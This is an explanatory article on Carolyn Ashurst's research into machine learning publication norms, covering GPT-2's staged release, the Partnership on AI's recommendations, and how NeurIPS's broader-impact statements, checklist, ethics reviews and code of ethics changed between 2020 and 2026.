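# Carolyn Ashurst on Responsible Publication and the NeurIPS Ethics Policy

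## What is the dispute over publishing machine learning research?

Carolyn Ashurst is a mathematician who works on AI governance, particularly what machine learning researchers owe to the people their work may affect. She earned her doctorate at the University of Bath and held technical jobs in government and finance before becoming a senior research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. She then moved to the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The OECD's list of AI experts describes her as a research fellow there, working on safe and ethical AI. According to a later biography on LLRX, a legal research site, she leads the institute's work on trust in AI for national security.

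Ashurst developed most of her arguments about publication with others. In 2021 she, Carina Prunkl, Markus Anderljung, Helena Webb, Jan Leike and Allan Dafoe published an article on requiring researchers to write about the wider effects of their papers. She also organised a workshop on the subject with Rosie Campbell, who then ran a project on publication at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, universities and civil society groups.

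Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. Researchers compete to get papers into a few conferences, and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the largest. In a seminar that the University of Oxford recorded in March 2021, Ashurst put its 2020 attendance at around 22,000. Papers get in through peer review, in which other researchers judge whether a submission is sound, new and significant. Researchers also post plenty of work directly to preprint sites and company blogs without this review.

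The dispute is over the field's publication norms, its shared expectations about what to publish, when, in what form and with what warnings. The traditional norm is to share papers, code and trained models openly. But much of the research is dual use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A method for swapping faces in video is useful to film studios and also to people who make fake pornography of someone without consent. Effects that come from later uses of research are called downstream consequences. The usual ethics review mostly misses them, because the institutional review boards that approve studies on human subjects look at how researchers carry out a study and seldom at what others may do with the results.

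People who want the norms to change have asked authors to write about possible harms and to sometimes hold work back. It is easy to support one of these requests without the other.

### The 2018 proposal on peer review

*It's Time to Do Something* is the best-known early call for disclosure. Twelve computing researchers posted the essay in March 2018 through the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the Association for Computing Machinery. In the essay, reissued in 2021, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues complained that computer scientists advertise the benefits of their work and leave out the harms, and compared them to doctors who write up a treatment and ignore its side effects.

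They proposed that reviewers use their existing power to insist that a paper or grant proposal address all its reasonable consequences, both good and bad, and support these claims with citations like any others. As a starting point for defining "reasonable", they suggested that authors should address any relevant harm that has had significant media coverage.

When a paper seems likely to do more harm than good, Hecht and colleagues wanted researchers to describe laws or further research that might change that. If a grant proposal could not make such a case, they thought reviewers should be very critical of it, since taxpayers have no reason to fund research that hurts them. They thought a finished paper should still be published, but that the researcher's choice of projects should count in hiring and promotion, much as plagiarism does.

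Under this scheme, reviewers reject papers for not discussing harm, rather than for the harm itself. In one of the essay's examples, a paper predicts illness from people's social media data without mentioning privacy or insurance. Reviewers would reject it for misrepresenting its consequences, but they could accept the same paper if it discussed them rigorously.

The obvious objection is that nobody can predict how others will use a technique. Hecht and colleagues replied that authors make such predictions whenever they promise benefits, so the field already accepts the uncertainty. This reply seems right for authors who justify their work by its applications, but less convincing for theorists who promise none. Hecht and colleagues also expected some authors to paste in boilerplate, but thought even that would improve on a literature that almost never mentioned harm. NeurIPS adopted a similar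 requirement in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist a year later.

### GPT-2 and staged release

On 14 February 2019 the AI laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but declined to release it. OpenAI had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the model could continue a prompt for a page or more in a matching style.

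OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding its trained language model, the dataset and the training code. It published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It accepted that other groups could rebuild the model, but believed that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the issue.

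The policy became a "staged release" in May, when OpenAI said it would publish a family of models gradually and study the effects of each before releasing the next. Four versions came out over nine months. OpenAI's later posts gave slightly different parameter counts for the three smallest, shown here in brackets.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full model | Released alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
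| 14 February | 117 million (124 million) | 8% | Technical paper, code for generating text |
| May | 345 million (355 million) | About a quarter | Sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August | 762 million (774 million) | Half | Technical report, template agreement for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | All | Code, a detector for GPT-2 text |

Between release stages, selected partners worked with the larger versions. In its August update, OpenAI named four partners and their research topics: Cornell University (whether readers believe the text), the Middlebury Institute (use by extremists), the University of Oregon (bias), and the University of Texas at Austin (detection). The Cornell researchers found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen the better GPT-2 samples, as a disinformation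 team might.

Synced, a technology news site, dated the final release to 5 November. By then, OpenAI could report that readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the half-size version. It cited the small gap as a reason to go ahead. Using four ideologies as test cases, the Middlebury team had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no working code and no actual cases.

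That last finding could mean that the delay worked or that the danger was never large. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. Other developers had also released larger models since August, so the final stage changed less than it would have in February. The episode produced useful measurements of the model but not of the delay's effect.

### Praise and objections

Reactions split largely by profession. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to build norms for risky research, even if GPT-2 itself was not especially risky. Many machine learning researchers saw it as a bid for attention that also made the work harder to replicate and verify. One day after the announcement, Howard (2019) described the response of academic language researchers as largely negative in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats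 in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. The Gradient published *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* and, soon after, an opposing article, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*.

The complaint about hype had a solid basis. The digital rights group EFF pointed out that OpenAI gave a few journalists access to the full model before the announcement, and headlines such as "Brace for the robot apocalypse" followed. The Next Web quoted the language researcher Matt Gardner, who knew of no researcher with the same access. This was a poor way to introduce a policy of caution, but the fault was in the publicity, and a laboratory could release a model in stages without repeating it.

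Other critics objected to the policy. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chip maker Nvidia, told VentureBeat that withholding the model hurt students and academics with the fewest resources and did little to stop malicious groups from copying it. By August, OpenAI had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though it wrote that nobody had publicly released a model of the full size. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quoted Vanya Cohen, a recent master's graduate who had built an open-source version.

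Cohen argued that withholding the model slowed the defenders more than the copiers, since large language models are the best tools for spotting the text they generate. OpenAI's results partly support this, as its detectors became more accurate when it trained them on the larger models' outputs. But defenders could train on such outputs without the model itself, because OpenAI had published about 250,000 sample texts per model configuration in May, including samples from the full-size version.

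The more measured assessments of OpenAI's staged release focused on the precedent it set. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staging was not particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, but that future projects would now see it as an option. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had already held back large models of their own that year. Peter Eckersley, research director of the Partnership on AI, called the release "a useful experiment" because of the debate it started. Eckersley had a tie to OpenAI, which was a member of the Partnership.

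### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

That debate contributed to a project on publication norms, and the Partnership on AI published *Managing the Risks of AI Research* on 6 May 2021. Campbell led the writing. Ashurst was one of more than twenty people who gave feedback, and the Partnership cited her article with Prunkl several times, but the recommendations are not hers. The report makes six, two for each of three groups.

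Individual researchers should state in their papers how large a contribution they claim, why they did the work, what its downstream consequences might be, and how much computing power it took. Readers can use the computing figure to judge, among other things, how easily an attacker could train something similar. Researchers should also routinely discuss consequences in their labs. The Partnership's rule of thumb is that the effort should match the size of the advance. A small improvement to face recognition needs only a sentence and a citation to a fuller discussion elsewhere, while a breakthrough needs original thought.

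Research leaders should review possible consequences early, while a team can still change its plans, and should praise people who point out risks. Conferences and journals should add to their reviewing criteria whether a paper engages with its possible consequences. They should also set up a separate process, with experts from several disciplines, to decide what to do about papers that look dangerous.

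The Partnership on AI wanted to keep the two reviews separate because authors will stop disclosing risks if reviewers reject papers because of those risks. The ordinary reviewer would grade the quality of the discussion, and the special panel would judge the danger without relying on the author's account alone. The panel should still look for a way to publish, such as cutting sensitive details, releasing in stages or giving code only to people it has vetted.

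Much of this comes from older fields. Biology's "biosafety levels" inspired the idea of sorting AI research by risk. The US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advises on whether to publish dual-use work, and the Partnership suggested that the AI community might want a similar body. It acknowledged that in one case the board recommended redactions and then reversed itself after seeing a revised manuscript, so nobody learned whether the scientists would have complied.

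At the University of Oxford seminar, Campbell described another model, coordinated disclosure, which comes from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a web browser, for example, tells the maker privately and allows a fixed time for repairs before making the flaw public. The analogy with AI is loose because no single organisation can fix the public's readiness to believe fake news the way a maker can fix its browser. Campbell also drew a warning from nuclear research, where some people argue that a more open culture could have prevented some of the devastation at Chernobyl.

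Although the Partnership was interested in restriction, it kept openness as the default. It held that most research should be shared as widely as possible, and that redaction and staged release should be used only in the rare cases where the risks outweigh the benefits.

### Do warnings help attackers?

The philosopher Peter Millican, who chaired the University of Oxford seminar, asked Campbell whether a statement of risks might simply give "bad guys ideas". She agreed that the concern was valid, since someone with bad intentions could look through the latest papers for ideas. She had no strong view on a solution, but suggested that authors could write statements that the conference does not publish, or that editors could redact certain impacts. The Partnership on AI later made a similar suggestion, that reviewers receive the full discussion and the public a trimmed version.

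How much this matters probably depends on the level of detail. OpenAI's public list of misuses in February 2019 named spam, phishing and fake news, which spammers presumably already knew about. A paper that explains how to carry out a particular attack would be more useful to an attacker. Redaction also has a drawback. A private statement may still make its author think, but it cannot build the public support for protective laws that Hecht and colleagues hoped for. Ashurst told the same audience that the results are useful to policymakers when authors think broadly about applications. Policymakers would need access to the statements to use them.

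Campbell also told the seminar about GPT-2. Ashurst spoke next, on self-governance, the rules a research community sets for itself. She listed questions on which machine learning researchers had no consensus, including how to balance openness against caution and whether to presume research beneficial until proven otherwise. She did not take a side on either question or judge OpenAI's decision. She argued that impact statements could do real good if done well, and that the field needed more places to debate these questions.

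Staged release is still used, but a model can leak before researchers have had time to study its effects, a weakness that GPT-2 did not expose. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered through a hosted service in 2022, planning to release the model's weights (its trained parameters) later. Someone leaked the weights after 12 days, while serious research on social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. Ashurst has since turned to how people use models once they have access. In an article carried by LLRX, she and her Turing colleagues Ardi Janjeva and Rick Hennessy discuss OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that depends on publicly available models such as Anthropic's Claude. They argue that its users, some deliberately and some by accident, greatly amplify the risks it introduces. This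 makes it harder to learn from releasing a weaker model first, because people may never use that model in the ways that cause harm.

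## How has NeurIPS changed what it asks authors about ethics?

Two years after Hecht and colleagues urged reviewers to insist that papers discuss harms, NeurIPS made this compulsory. Its *Call For Papers* (2020) required authors to include "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work", covering its ethical aspects and future consequences for society, and told them to discuss both good and bad outcomes. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) report in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that the organisers did this because they thought the field had become influential enough that researchers had to consider misuse and failure as well as useful products.

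Reactions to the rule were mixed. In VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), Roger Grosse of Toronto's Vector Institute complained that it would trivialise important issues. Joe Redmon, who had given up computer vision research because of its possible dangers, thought almost no facial recognition research would get published if people took its wider effects seriously. Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute and a year later a co-chair of the conference's ethics review, called the rule a step in the right direction.

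### The 2020 rules

The impact statement came after the paper and didn't count toward its eight-page limit. Authors could make it as long as they liked.

In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) let authors write that the discussion was "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical or too general to have a foreseeable application. It gave everyone else a few model sentences on benefits, harms and the results of system failure. It also linked to Hecht and colleagues' essay and to a blog post from the Centre for the Governance of AI. That year, the Centre published a guide to the statements, written by Ashurst and six colleagues.

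NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) asked reviewers whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact of their work, with "yes", "no" or "only partially" as answers. The guidelines also asked whether the submission itself raised ethical concerns, but told reviewers to ignore any such concerns when scoring the paper. If the area chair (the senior researcher overseeing a paper's reviews) agreed with a concern, the paper could go to a separate group with expertise in both ethics and machine learning.

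NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions and accepted 1,898 (NeurIPS, 2020). Prunkl and colleagues, drawing on the program chairs' analysis, report that only 13 papers went to the ethics reviewers. Four of these were rejected, and seven were accepted on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic datasets. Prunkl and colleagues do not give the outcome for the other two. The figure of 13 is a poor guide to how many submissions raised ethical problems, because the organisers only passed on flagged papers that had strong technical reviews.

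### Could NeurIPS reject a paper on ethical grounds alone?

In its 2020 call, NeurIPS reserved the right to reject a submission for ethical reasons "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". Its examples were methods, applications or data that create or reinforce unfair bias, or whose primary purpose is harm or injury. NeurIPS seems to have used this power, since VentureBeat's *NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) reported four rejections on ethical grounds, all of papers with strong technical reviews. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, which Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues presented in August 2022, is therefore wrong that rejection solely on ethical grounds only became possible in 2021.

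The confusion probably comes from a narrower promise NeurIPS made to authors, that it would not reject a submission solely because of the broader impact section. A paper with a bad statement was therefore protected, but it could still be rejected for objectionable research. Even that protection had limits, because some conditional acceptances required authors to rewrite the statement, and an author who refused would presumably have lost the acceptance.

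If anything, the ethics reviewers lost formal power in 2021. In early 2020, Michael Littman, the conference's communications chair, told VentureBeat that a flagged paper needed a positive assessment from them to be accepted. The 2021 chairs made the ethics reviewers advisers and kept for themselves the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds "in extreme cases".

### The 2021 checklist

Those chairs also abolished the compulsory statement and explained why in a blog post, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021). They had read authors' feedback from a 2020 survey, listened to the workshop that Ashurst co-organised, looked at similar efforts elsewhere and talked to researchers inside and outside the field. They concluded that authors wanted more guidance on doing research responsibly and more flexibility in how they wrote about it. The post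 includes no survey figures, so it is hard to tell how many authors held either view. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues suggest in *AI Ethics Statements* (2021) that hostility to the requirement may have contributed to the decision.

NeurIPS already had a checklist on reproducibility, meaning whether other people can repeat a paper's results. The chairs widened it to cover research ethics and effects on society, and built it into the template authors use to format their papers. NeurIPS's *Checklist* (2021) asked all authors, "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" It also asked whether they had described the work's limitations, and whether they had read and followed the ethics review guidelines. The question about societal impacts no longer mentioned benefits, which the 2020 rule had given the same weight as harms.

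Authors could answer "yes", "no" or "n/a" and add a short justification or point to the relevant part of the paper. Beygelzimer and colleagues preferred "yes" but accepted "no" in some cases, and did not treat a "no" as a reason to reject a paper. They planned to tell reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations and harms. The Partnership on AI gave similar advice that May.

Authors no longer needed a separate section and could discuss harms wherever it felt natural. But the discussion now had to fit within the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine.

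The conference also published ethics guidelines for the first time. In 2020 the ethics reviewers had worked from guidelines that authors could not see. *NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Guidelines* (Bengio, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2021) describes how a committee of eight, including legal scholars and AI ethics researchers, expanded these into a public document. The document's first part lists possible harms to society, such as injury and environmental damage. The second covers the conduct of research, including consent and personal information in datasets. The committee said it was responding to requests for more structure and transparency, and cited the article by Prunkl, Ashurst and their co-authors as one of them. This is a fairly direct case of Ashurst's work influencing the policy, though the committee also cited two other sources.

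### Ashurst's view of the switch

Ashurst and colleagues saw losses and a possible gain in the change. Under the old rule, writing about impact took time but didn't count toward the page limit. The 2021 chairs added a page to compensate, but authors could use it for anything, so they now had to choose between, for example, a paragraph on surveillance and another experiment. Because acceptance depends mainly on technical merit, the experiment is usually the better choice for the researcher.

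They also expected the discussions to be harder to track. In 2020 every accepted paper had a labelled section, so Ashurst's team could extract all 1,898 with software. Extraction became less reliable once authors could put their remarks in the introduction, the conclusion or an appendix.

The switch may have helped integrate ethics into research. A section placed after the main paper is cut off from the research it discusses, and Ashurst and colleagues acknowledged the argument that researchers should think about society while they do the work. Before the switch, Ashurst, Prunkl and colleagues had warned that a separate statement could suggest that ethics is a tick-box exercise added as an afterthought. They also noted that the funding body UK Research and Innovation had dropped its "Pathways to Impact" requirement because it wanted impact embedded in project proposals.

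A checklist is an odd remedy for that problem, but it has the advantage that authors see it in the template while they are writing, when they may still be able to change something. NeurIPS papers describe finished research, though, so neither format can do much to influence which projects researchers choose. Authors can also discuss harms anywhere in the paper, or leave them out.

### What authors did with the new freedom

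Many accepted papers in 2021 did not discuss societal impact. Liu and colleagues used software to search the papers for five phrases, such as "societal impact" and "negative impact", and found discussions in 768 of them, or 32.9%. Of these, about four-fifths had a discussion in the main body and 28.9% had one in an appendix; some had both. For comparison, Ashurst's team had judged that about 10% of the 2020 papers opted out and the rest at least attempted a discussion.

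| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Separate impact statement | Checklist, with discussion of harms encouraged |
| Effects to discuss | Positive and negative | Negative |
| Space | Outside the eight-page limit | Inside the nine-page limit |
| Accepted papers with a discussion | About 90% | 32.9% |
| Median length | 136 words | 113 words, in the main body |

The search could have missed discussions that used other words. Liu and colleagues checked by reading 12 of the 1,566 papers the software had passed over, and found none that discussed social impact. A sample this small is statistically compatible with the software having missed discussions in up to about 22% of those papers. Even then, fewer than half of the 2021 papers would have had one, so the fall is real. The obvious explanation is that NeurIPS stopped requiring the section, although a before-and-after comparison cannot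 separate the effect of that change from the effect of the tighter space.

Liu and colleagues read and categorised a random sample of 231 of the 768 discussions. Although NeurIPS had asked about harms, 36% covered benefits, usually alongside harms but sometimes instead of them. In 14%, authors blamed malicious users, and in 18% they warned about using the method in settings it was not meant for. Authors proposed a way to reduce a harm in only 26 discussions (11%), and in five they had put one into practice. Others left the problem to practitioners, their subfield or future work.

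Liu and colleagues read this as authors denying that they had much control over the consequences. That seems a little harsh in places, since someone who proves a result about clustering does have limited influence over how others use it. But the low number of proposed remedies is harder to excuse, because the ethics guidelines explicitly asked for them. These findings do not show whether the discussions were better or worse than in 2020, because the team did not apply the same categories to the earlier statements.

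### A larger and milder ethics review

Ethics review grew while the rule for authors became looser. In *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) describe how the conference recruited 105 ethics reviewers and sent them every flagged paper, regardless of its chance of acceptance on technical grounds. They wanted the process to be educational, including for authors whose papers were weak. Technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9% (the retrospective also gives 264 as the number flagged). The most common concerns were inappropriate applications (52 papers), privacy and security (51) and research integrity issues such as plagiarism (47).

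Of the flagged papers, 250 received at least one ethics review and 202 received two. Most reviewers who found a problem asked for more discussion. The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made changes, and all eight eventually got in. They rejected one other paper because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final-version deadline. A separate track for datasets and benchmarks, which joined the process late, had ten flagged papers and one rejection partly for ethical reasons.

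The weak point was deciding which papers to flag for ethics review, which depended heavily on who read them. As part of a wider experiment, NeurIPS gave 882 submissions to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but they agreed on only three. That was still more agreement than chance would predict, since random flagging would have produced an average overlap of less than one paper.

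Reviewers mistakenly flagged some papers for bad presentation or for plagiarism, which the form had wrongly listed as an ethics category. They also missed papers that used datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. The chairs found these papers late in the process by searching for keywords.

The ethics reviewers also disagreed with each other. Percentages from Bengio and colleagues imply that, when a paper had two ethics reviews, both reviewers found an ethical issue about 39% of the time, neither did about 35% of the time, and they split about 26% of the time. Unless they read the whole paper, the reviewers also struggled to judge whether authors had dealt with an issue, because the pointers in the checklist were not enough. This is the tracking problem that Ashurst's team described, and the chairs conceded that designated sections would make the judgment easier.

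Authors who replied to their ethics reviews mostly cooperated. Liu and colleagues read 96 public ethics reviews of 50 papers. About 67% of the reviews recommended adding material and 6% recommended removing some. Authors replied to 56 reviews, and each time they accepted at least some of the suggestions. One group, for example, agreed to replace an image dataset that its creators had withdrawn. But the sample makes the process look better than it was, because it includes every flagged paper that NeurIPS accepted and leaves out 215 rejected papers whose ethics reviews stayed private.

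### From guidelines to a code, 2022 to 2026

NeurIPS (2022) invited 328 people to serve as ethics reviewers and released a provisional Code of Ethics. The final code followed in 2023. According to NeurIPS (2023), reviewers flagged 474 papers in 2022 (4.37% of submissions) and 502 in 2023 (3.77%). Both rates are higher than the 2.9% in 2021. Reviewers flagged papers inconsistently in 2021, so the rise may be due more to their habits than to the research.

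The current rules keep the 2021 arrangement. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook requires the checklist but not a section titled "broader impacts". It says authors "should still consider" possible negative effects on society and may discuss them anywhere in the paper, within the nine-page limit. The checklist does not count toward that limit. NeurIPS warns authors not to delete it from the template, because papers without it face "desk rejection", meaning rejection without review.

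Authors therefore face a much clearer penalty for omitting the checklist than for failing to discuss possible harms. The *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) did say that NeurIPS expected submissions to discuss such harms and how to reduce them. The code asks authors to be open about known or anticipated consequences, but lets them do so through the checklist.

The code has stricter rules about the research itself. NeurIPS refuses work whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. It requires researchers to pay crowdworkers at least the local minimum wage, and bars the use of withdrawn datasets except for audit or critical assessment. It can investigate violations even after publication. Penalties include revoking a paper's publication status, restricting its authors at future conferences and informing their institutions.

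The code also includes a publication norm like those debated over GPT-2. Under the code, researchers should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as making users agree to a code of conduct before they get access. Researchers who expose a security flaw should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure. Neither provision calls for withholding a paper, and elsewhere the code calls for enough information to reproduce the results. Authors have to settle any conflict between these provisions and reproducibility themselves.

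NeurIPS still conducts ethics reviews, but outsiders can see somewhat less of them. Hyland and Moss (2026) explain in *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Ethics Reviewers* that the conference does not publicly label flagged submissions, and that authors whose papers are accepted choose whether to publish their ethics reviews. In 2021, Liu's team could read the ethics reviews of every accepted paper. The new rule protects authors from embarrassment over a mistaken flag, but it would make that study hard to repeat.

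### Other conferences

Other computing conferences judged papers on ethics before NeurIPS did. Prunkl and colleagues describe networking conferences that required approval from an institutional review board for research on users and reserved the right to assess the ethics themselves. In 2015 one of them, SIGCOMM, considered a study of internet censorship that had used thousands of people's browsers, without those people's knowledge, to test access to websites. After long debate, the committee published the paper with a statement at the top about the ethical controversy. Those conferences looked at harm done during the research, whereas NeurIPS also asked about later uses.

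Other conferences have since borrowed the NeurIPS checklist. ICML (2024), the International Conference on Machine Learning, based its paper guidelines on the 2022 version. It asked authors the same question about negative societal impacts, and asked reviewers to consider the guidelines in their evaluations.

The language research community has gone further. ACL Rolling Review, which serves the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics, based its *Responsible NLP Research checklist* largely on the 2021 NeurIPS version. But it also expects authors to discuss their work's limitations and any potential societal impacts, positive or negative, in the paper itself. Incorrect or misleading answers can lead to desk rejection. Since the EMNLP conference in 2025, accepted papers have included the completed checklist as an appendix, a change announced in ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP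 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025). In 2021 NeurIPS had only encouraged this. Readers now know where to find an author's answers and can compare them with the paper, which partly solves the tracking problem.

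## Did the 2020 impact statements work, on Ashurst's evidence?

NeurIPS gave authors very brief instructions for the 2020 statements, so Ashurst's first contribution was unofficial advice, written with Anderljung and colleagues as *A Guide to Writing the NeurIPS Impact Statement*. They thought practice in assessing impact could, over time, teach machine learning researchers about technology governance and help them work with policymakers and other academics. At the University of Oxford seminar, Ashurst said she hoped others would build on the guide as they learned what authors found hard. It is difficult to tell how much the guide helped, because the dataset she later compiled does not record who had read it.

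### What Ashurst and her co-authors expected

In their 2021 article for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Prunkl and colleagues compared the requirement with older rules to work out how it might succeed or fail. Institutional review boards examine a study before it starts, but they mainly look at harm to its participants. Funding bodies also act early and ask about wider effects on society, but their wording encourages applicants to write about benefits. NeurIPS asked all authors about wider effects, good and bad, but only after they had finished the research. At that stage a conference can usually do little more than change how researchers write up a study, whereas a review board can make them redesign it.

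Recent evidence suggests that this lateness matters. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) followed rejected or withdrawn papers that reviewers had flagged for ethics at another large conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations. Of the 446 they found that later reappeared in public, 217 showed no visible response to the concern and 153 had mainly changed the wording. Only 76 (17%) had new methods or procedures, such as an added safety test or the removal of identifying details.

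The study misses projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and it covers reviewers' objections rather than authors' own impact statements. But if authors seldom rework a finished project when a reviewer objects, they are probably even less likely to rework one because of a paragraph they wrote themselves. An impact statement has a better chance of influencing an author's next project.

Asking earlier raises a dilemma that David Collingridge described in the 1980s, which Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) cite in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody can foresee its effects on society. By the time people can see those effects, change is slow and expensive.

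Prunkl and colleagues describe a British experiment, studied by Owen and Goldberg, in which nanoscience researchers had to list the risks of their projects when they applied for a grant. Most wrote about relatively minor risks such as laboratory safety. Very few mentioned effects on the environment, and none mentioned future effects on society. In interviews, applicants said they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". The applicants who went further had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

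Even so, Prunkl and colleagues hoped for four benefits from the NeurIPS rule:

- **Anticipation:** authors know the technical limits of their methods, so they might spot some problems before anyone else.
- **Action:** policymakers could then prepare laws, and researchers could look for fixes or change direction.
- **Reflection and awareness:** writing the statements might produce a generation of researchers who are used to thinking about consequences.
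- **Coordination:** the statements together could show which risks researchers agree on and where they need help from other fields.

They also saw six risks. The statements might simply be poor. A short compulsory section might trivialise ethics by implying that anyone can work out a technology's effects without much study. They likened this to asking ethicists whether a concept such as fairness is computationally feasible. Authors might resent the subject, and readers might feel falsely secure if authors left out serious harms. The rule might suggest that individual researchers are the best judges of their own work. Finally, the field might split along political or institutional lines.

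Prunkl and colleagues attributed these risks mostly to authors' circumstances. One machine learning method can have many uses, and computer scientists rarely have training in predicting social effects. NeurIPS had not said precisely what the statements were for or how reviewers would judge them. Time spent on a statement was time away from the paper. Authors also had reasons to play down harms, particularly if their employer had commercial or legal interests to protect.

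Prunkl and colleagues proposed improvements to transparency, guidance, incentives and deliberation. They wanted conferences to explain the purpose of the statements and how reviewers assess them, and to supply examples, training and access to ethics experts. To encourage authors to write better statements, they suggested prizes, citations of good statements, and review of the statements, possibly with rejection for inadequate ones. They also wanted a public debate informed by data on how the rule was working.

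At the seminar, Ashurst called transparency and guidance straightforward first steps and said that incentives were harder. That seems right, because a prize reaches only a few authors and a minimum standard needs reviewers who can apply it consistently. Review boards often reach different decisions on similar studies, even though they ask a much narrower question. Guidance is not entirely simple either, since too little produces poor statements and too much produces boilerplate.

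*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) suggests that conferences could collect the statement when authors register their abstract. This might stop authors from writing it at the last minute, but they would still have done most of the research by then.

### Authors' objections and Ashurst's replies

Many authors disliked the requirement. Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), who worked at the Montreal company Element AI, surveyed researchers about it for *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*. They advertised the anonymous survey on social media, email lists and Slack, and 50 people answered, 37 of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS. The sample is small, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to reply, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what authors thought.

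Of the respondents, 56% said "broader impact" was not the right way to frame the requirement, and 44% said it was. Some said they were not qualified to assess the impact of their work. Others thought their research was so theoretical that they could only speculate, and one wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Another called the statement "one more burden that falls on the shoulders of already overworked researchers".

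The burden seems to have been light. The vast majority spent less than two hours on the statement, and almost half said it was not challenging. They also had little reason to spend longer. More than three-quarters of those who had submitted believed the conference had not considered the statements at all, and almost 90% thought it was unclear how reviewers would assess them. When Abuhamad and Rheault asked what would have helped most, 92% chose examples.

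Ashurst had some sympathy with the objections. She told the University of Oxford audience that her first reaction was to wonder what theorists would write. She pointed out that NeurIPS let them opt out, but encouraged them to think about the effects of their wider field. This reply is not very convincing, because hundreds of theorists writing about the same few fields would mostly repeat each other. Citing one good discussion would work as well, as the Partnership on AI later suggested for small advances.

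Boyarskaya and colleagues give a better reason for researchers who develop general methods to take part. Developers built general sentiment classifiers, which label text as positive or negative, to assess product reviews, and people later used them to predict suicidal intent. Researchers who develop such a method may not foresee that use, but they know what data they tested it on and can warn people about using it in other settings.

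Ashurst agreed that technical researchers cannot anticipate impacts alone and that the field needs specialists to think through the possible impacts in different settings. When asked at the seminar whether AI was reinventing processes that medicine and psychology already had, she replied that machine learning should adopt their protections for research participants, but that impact statements address a wider question. Prunkl and colleagues expected the burden of impact statements to shrink as guidance improved, and noted that many people would think the duty to reduce harm justified it.

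### What the authors wrote

Ashurst then tested these expectations with Emmie Hine, Paul Sedille and Alexis Carlier. They combined the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers with information on each paper's subject and its authors' institutions. The mean length was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 (136 by another count). NeurIPS had given authors a 191-word example, so many may have thought the conference wanted a paragraph.

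| Main subject area | Papers | Opted out | Mean length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 words |
| Optimisation | 125 | 24% | 118 words |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 words |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 words |
| All papers | 1,898 | 10% | 169 words |

Theory and optimisation papers made up about a sixth of the conference but around two-fifths of the opt-outs. This is roughly what one would expect, since NeurIPS let theorists opt out. Three-quarters of the theory papers still had some kind of statement.

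The overall opt-out rate depends on a few judgment calls. Ashurst and colleagues assumed that any statement longer than 60 words was a real attempt, and sorted the 361 shorter ones by hand. They counted 185 as opt-outs, of which 140 were clear and 45 came from a group of 74 ambiguous statements. In one of the ambiguous statements, the authors wrote that their method "brings risk" and did not elaborate. The opt-out rate would be about 7% (140 of 1,898) if none of the ambiguous statements were counted, and about 11% (214) if all of them were.

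Either way, most authors wrote something. The figure is a weaker measure of effort, because 176 of the statements that the team counted as attempts were also no longer than 60 words.

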